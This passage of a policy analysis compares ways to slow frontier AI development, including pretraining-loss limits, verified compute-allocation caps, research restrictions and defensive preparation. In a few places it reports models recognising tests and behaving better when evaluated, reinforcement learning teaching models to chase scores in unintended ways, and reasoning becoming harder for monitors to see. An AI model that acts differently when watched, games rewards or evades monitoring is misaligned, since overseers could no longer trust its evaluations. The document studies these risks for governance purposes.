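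*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Testers could use problems that no human has solved, since these have no obvious ceiling. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Fable 5.2, the strongest of four recent Claude models, showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

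A government that wants one overall capability limit could use an index such as the ECI, which combines many tests. It would have to run the index itself, because Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal tests and, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026.

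Independent assessors could instead estimate the overall risk from a company's work, including its safeguards. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider this the best system in principle, because a company could earn permission to go faster by becoming safer. Their example is a limit of 1 percent per month on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A company that only just met this limit every month would have an 11 percent chance of causing such a disaster within a year. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and the researchers accept that a subjective estimate leaves room for incompetence and political abuse.

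### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, along with other measurements. A company would promise not to train a model with a loss below the limit until research on understanding and monitoring AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and this single number reflects a wide range of abilities. Loss also keeps falling after models have reached the top score on ordinary tests.

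A loss limit has a clear advantage over a FLOP threshold when pretraining gets more efficient. If a new method let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model would be just as close to the limit as before, so legislators would not need to update the limit.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He finds loss useful for research, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows the figures he used, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

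| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. The relationship between loss and capability has also been unstable in the other direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but its capability scores did not speed up as much.

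Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under the limit, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent.

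On that evidence, a loss limit could roughly halve the speed of progress. But the leading companies' unpublished models may follow a different pattern, and companies under a limit would put more effort into everything it didn't cover. The sample also leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, and a loss limit would completely miss another efficiency shock of that kind.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. This would barely hurt the company, because customers don't pay for low loss. Understating a capability score would hurt it more, since it would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could manipulate the loss figure. They expect competent auditors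 to catch flagrant cases, but warn that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

The third drawback concerns safety. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would rely on more intense reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores in unintended ways. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach the model bad habits. Kaplan compared four models that went through this later training at about the same time. The score on automated tests for bad behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better).

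This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better partly because it recognised the tests. By contrast, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the monitoring AI systems to improve as well.

Larsen and his co-authors raise a further problem that matters more for sudden gains. A loss limit stops companies from using better pretraining methods, but not from inventing more. If efficiency improved 3× per year under an 18-month limit, companies would have a fivefold gain waiting when the limit ended, or fifteenfold at 6× per year. A company that applied the whole gain to its next model would produce an efficiency shock caused by the policy itself. The unused methods could also leak to a developer who had never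 accepted the limit.

The three researchers support a loss limit anyway, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a delay is valuable even if progress speeds up later, and that governments could lift the limit gradually. They would support it much more strongly if companies also had to slow the research. They doubt that a loss limit would be enough on its own, because today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

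Some companies may cross a limit before anyone agrees on it. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 on the company's own scale, but by November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model at 0.225. Anthropic would use loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. It has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

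### Limits on how companies use their compute

Governments could limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable without limiting any single training run. To do that, they would need to know how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen propose a system of verified disclosures. Each company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many chip-hours it took. The company sorts the jobs by purpose and converts the chip-hours into H100-equivalents. It then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

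In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safety and other research, and 4 percent for systems that watch for misuse. The rest is idle. A government could cap the share used for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and don't think one year would be enough. They would use the time to negotiate something more lasting, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement.

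Tadepalli's formula for research progress provides a check on the estimate. If research compute fell from 64 to 15 percent of the total and the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would slow to (15 ÷ 64)^0.45, or 52 percent of its former pace. If the explosion had otherwise been about 13 months away, this would delay it by a year. If AI systems did most of the research on the same chips, the cap would also reduce the number of those systems, and the delay would be longer.

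An efficiency shock would weaken such a cap without making it useless. If experiments became 4.3 times as efficient, the company could run as many with 15 percent of its chips as it used to run with 64 percent. Growth in the number of chips would also weaken the cap. If a company's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, 15 percent of it would exceed the old research allocation after about 18 months. The cap would therefore have to tighten over time, but officials wouldn't have to guess how much compute a dangerous model needs. Even after a breakthrough, a company with 15 percent of its chips in research would advance more slowly than one with 64 percent.

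The hardest part is deciding which work counts. Dean and Larsen would include any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they have no crisp definition. Lifland and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by setting minimum shares for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work, and publish all code and results from the safety work, with few exceptions. A company would be unlikely to hide valuable capabilities research in work that its competitors could read.

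These rules would cost companies less than a shutdown, because in a shortage like the one in 2026 they could sell the computing time they took away from research. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute for customers in the first half of that year, so a 70 percent minimum would have more than doubled the amount it could sell. The public would see slower progress in medicine and other fields that benefit from better models.

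Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. If a company promises to wait before using a new model for research, an auditor can confirm this only by accounting for every chip that might be running the model. The auditor could accept a false description of the known chips or miss other chips. Better algorithms make both failures more serious because the misreported or missed chips could do more.

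Opponents worry that a cap on American companies would let China overtake them. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This is reasonable while Chinese companies depend on American advances, but it would fail if one of them discovered a much more efficient method itself. The cap would then restrict only the American companies, which would no longer be in the lead.

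### Restrictions on research

Slowing the discovery of better algorithms would address the cause of efficiency shocks. The least intrusive way would be to limit the compute available for experiments. Barnett (2025) examined whether this could work in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total FLOP and hardware speed of the original experiments for each. The table gives five examples and converts the compute into time on one H100 running at 30 percent of its peak speed.

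| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits words into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 8 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 37 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable at lower cost | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces how often a chip fetches data from memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 24 days |
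| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's parameters, and the extra numbers needed to update them, among many chips | Negligible | Needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. About half of them would still have been possible if no project could have used more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A cap of eight H100s gave about the same result. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of work.

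The study may underestimate the compute that research needs. It counts the experiments in published papers but not the failures before them or the later work showing that a method succeeded in larger models. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers with few chips would have planned smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner, so a cap might have prevented fewer of the innovations than Barnett's count suggests.

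The count also gives every innovation equal weight. According to Gundlach's research, the transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that his team could explain, yet its inventors needed only eight chips, each far slower than an H100. A cap that stopped half the innovations could therefore have stopped much less than half the progress. But researchers under a cap might overlook a method whose advantage appears only in large runs.

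Caps may become more effective, because experiments are growing. Among innovations that required significant compute, total FLOP rose 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed rose 2.1-fold. If those trends continued until 2028, a typical new method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. That many chips would still be a small fraction of what a leading company owns, so the government would have to restrict the company's experiments and not just its largest training runs.

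Lawmakers could instead restrict research into more efficient training, as the MIRI agreement would. They could require a licence to do it or ban publication of the results. The closest precedent is American nuclear weapons law, which since 1946 has treated weapon designs as secret even when a private citizen works them out from public information. In 1979 a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

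AI research would be much harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons research, because building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, while a programmer can test some training methods on a few rented chips. Many improvements also have ordinary uses, such as lowering electricity bills, so a broad ban on research would stop much harmless work. A narrow ban might still be useful, because most large experiments happen at a small number of companies whose employees could report violations.

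A ban on publication alone would delay small groups and foreign rivals. But it would also make the risks harder for outsiders to judge, which is one reason Plan A makes research public.

Governments could also limit which AI systems may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing a company to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would give people time to find out whether a model was trustworthy before it helped build its successor. A tenfold efficiency gain would not make the older models more capable, but if it also let them run on a tenth of the compute, the company could run ten times as many. To enforce the rule, an auditor would have to inspect the company's computing records.

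### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

If governments can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading, they can still reduce the harm it does. Software companies could use strong models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good models. Firms that make custom DNA could check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and detect outbreaks sooner. These measures work whether the attacker's model took 10^26 or 10^22 FLOP to train.

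IFP recommends investing now in cybersecurity and defences against biological attack. It favours policies that target serious and irreversible harms, and that are cheap or useful even if AI research does not accelerate. Epidemics and computer crime already cause great damage without advanced AI, so protecting against them passes that test. Better ventilation, for example, makes a hospital safer however AI develops, whereas a badly set FLOP threshold can achieve nothing.

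An efficiency shock could leave no time to build these defences, and even steady progress leaves little time. If efficiency grows 3× a year, a defence that takes two years to build would be ready about a month before a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips caught up. At 6× a year, it would be about nine months late.

The main objection to preparation is that some dangers favour the attacker. IFP notes that existing models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on certain laboratory problems. One person might release a virus in an afternoon, while protecting everyone else takes years and the cooperation of many governments. Preparation also offers little protection from a highly capable AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. Preparation can still reduce the number of victims, and it depends less on finding the developer in time than any other measure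 discussed here.

### The alternatives compared

| Approach | What it measures or changes | When it acts | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies | Revenue or research spending | Before and during development | A small newcomer with an efficient method | Paperwork for large companies with harmless projects |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | During or after training | Unknown developers and abilities that tests miss | Expert testers and access to secret models |
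| Loss limits | How well a base model predicts text | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Gains outside pretraining, manipulated scores and a build-up of unused methods | Slower progress and possibly riskier reinforcement learning |
| Compute-allocation caps | Share of chips used for capabilities research | Continuously | Hidden chips, mislabelled work and much more efficient experiments | Slower progress and intrusive audits |
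| Research restrictions | Which experiments people run or publish | Before a new method exists | Small experiments, leaks and discoveries abroad | Lost science and limits on free speech |
| Social preparation | How much harm a capability can do | Before and after the capability spreads | Attacks that are much easier than defence, or too little time | Public spending, much of it useful anyway |
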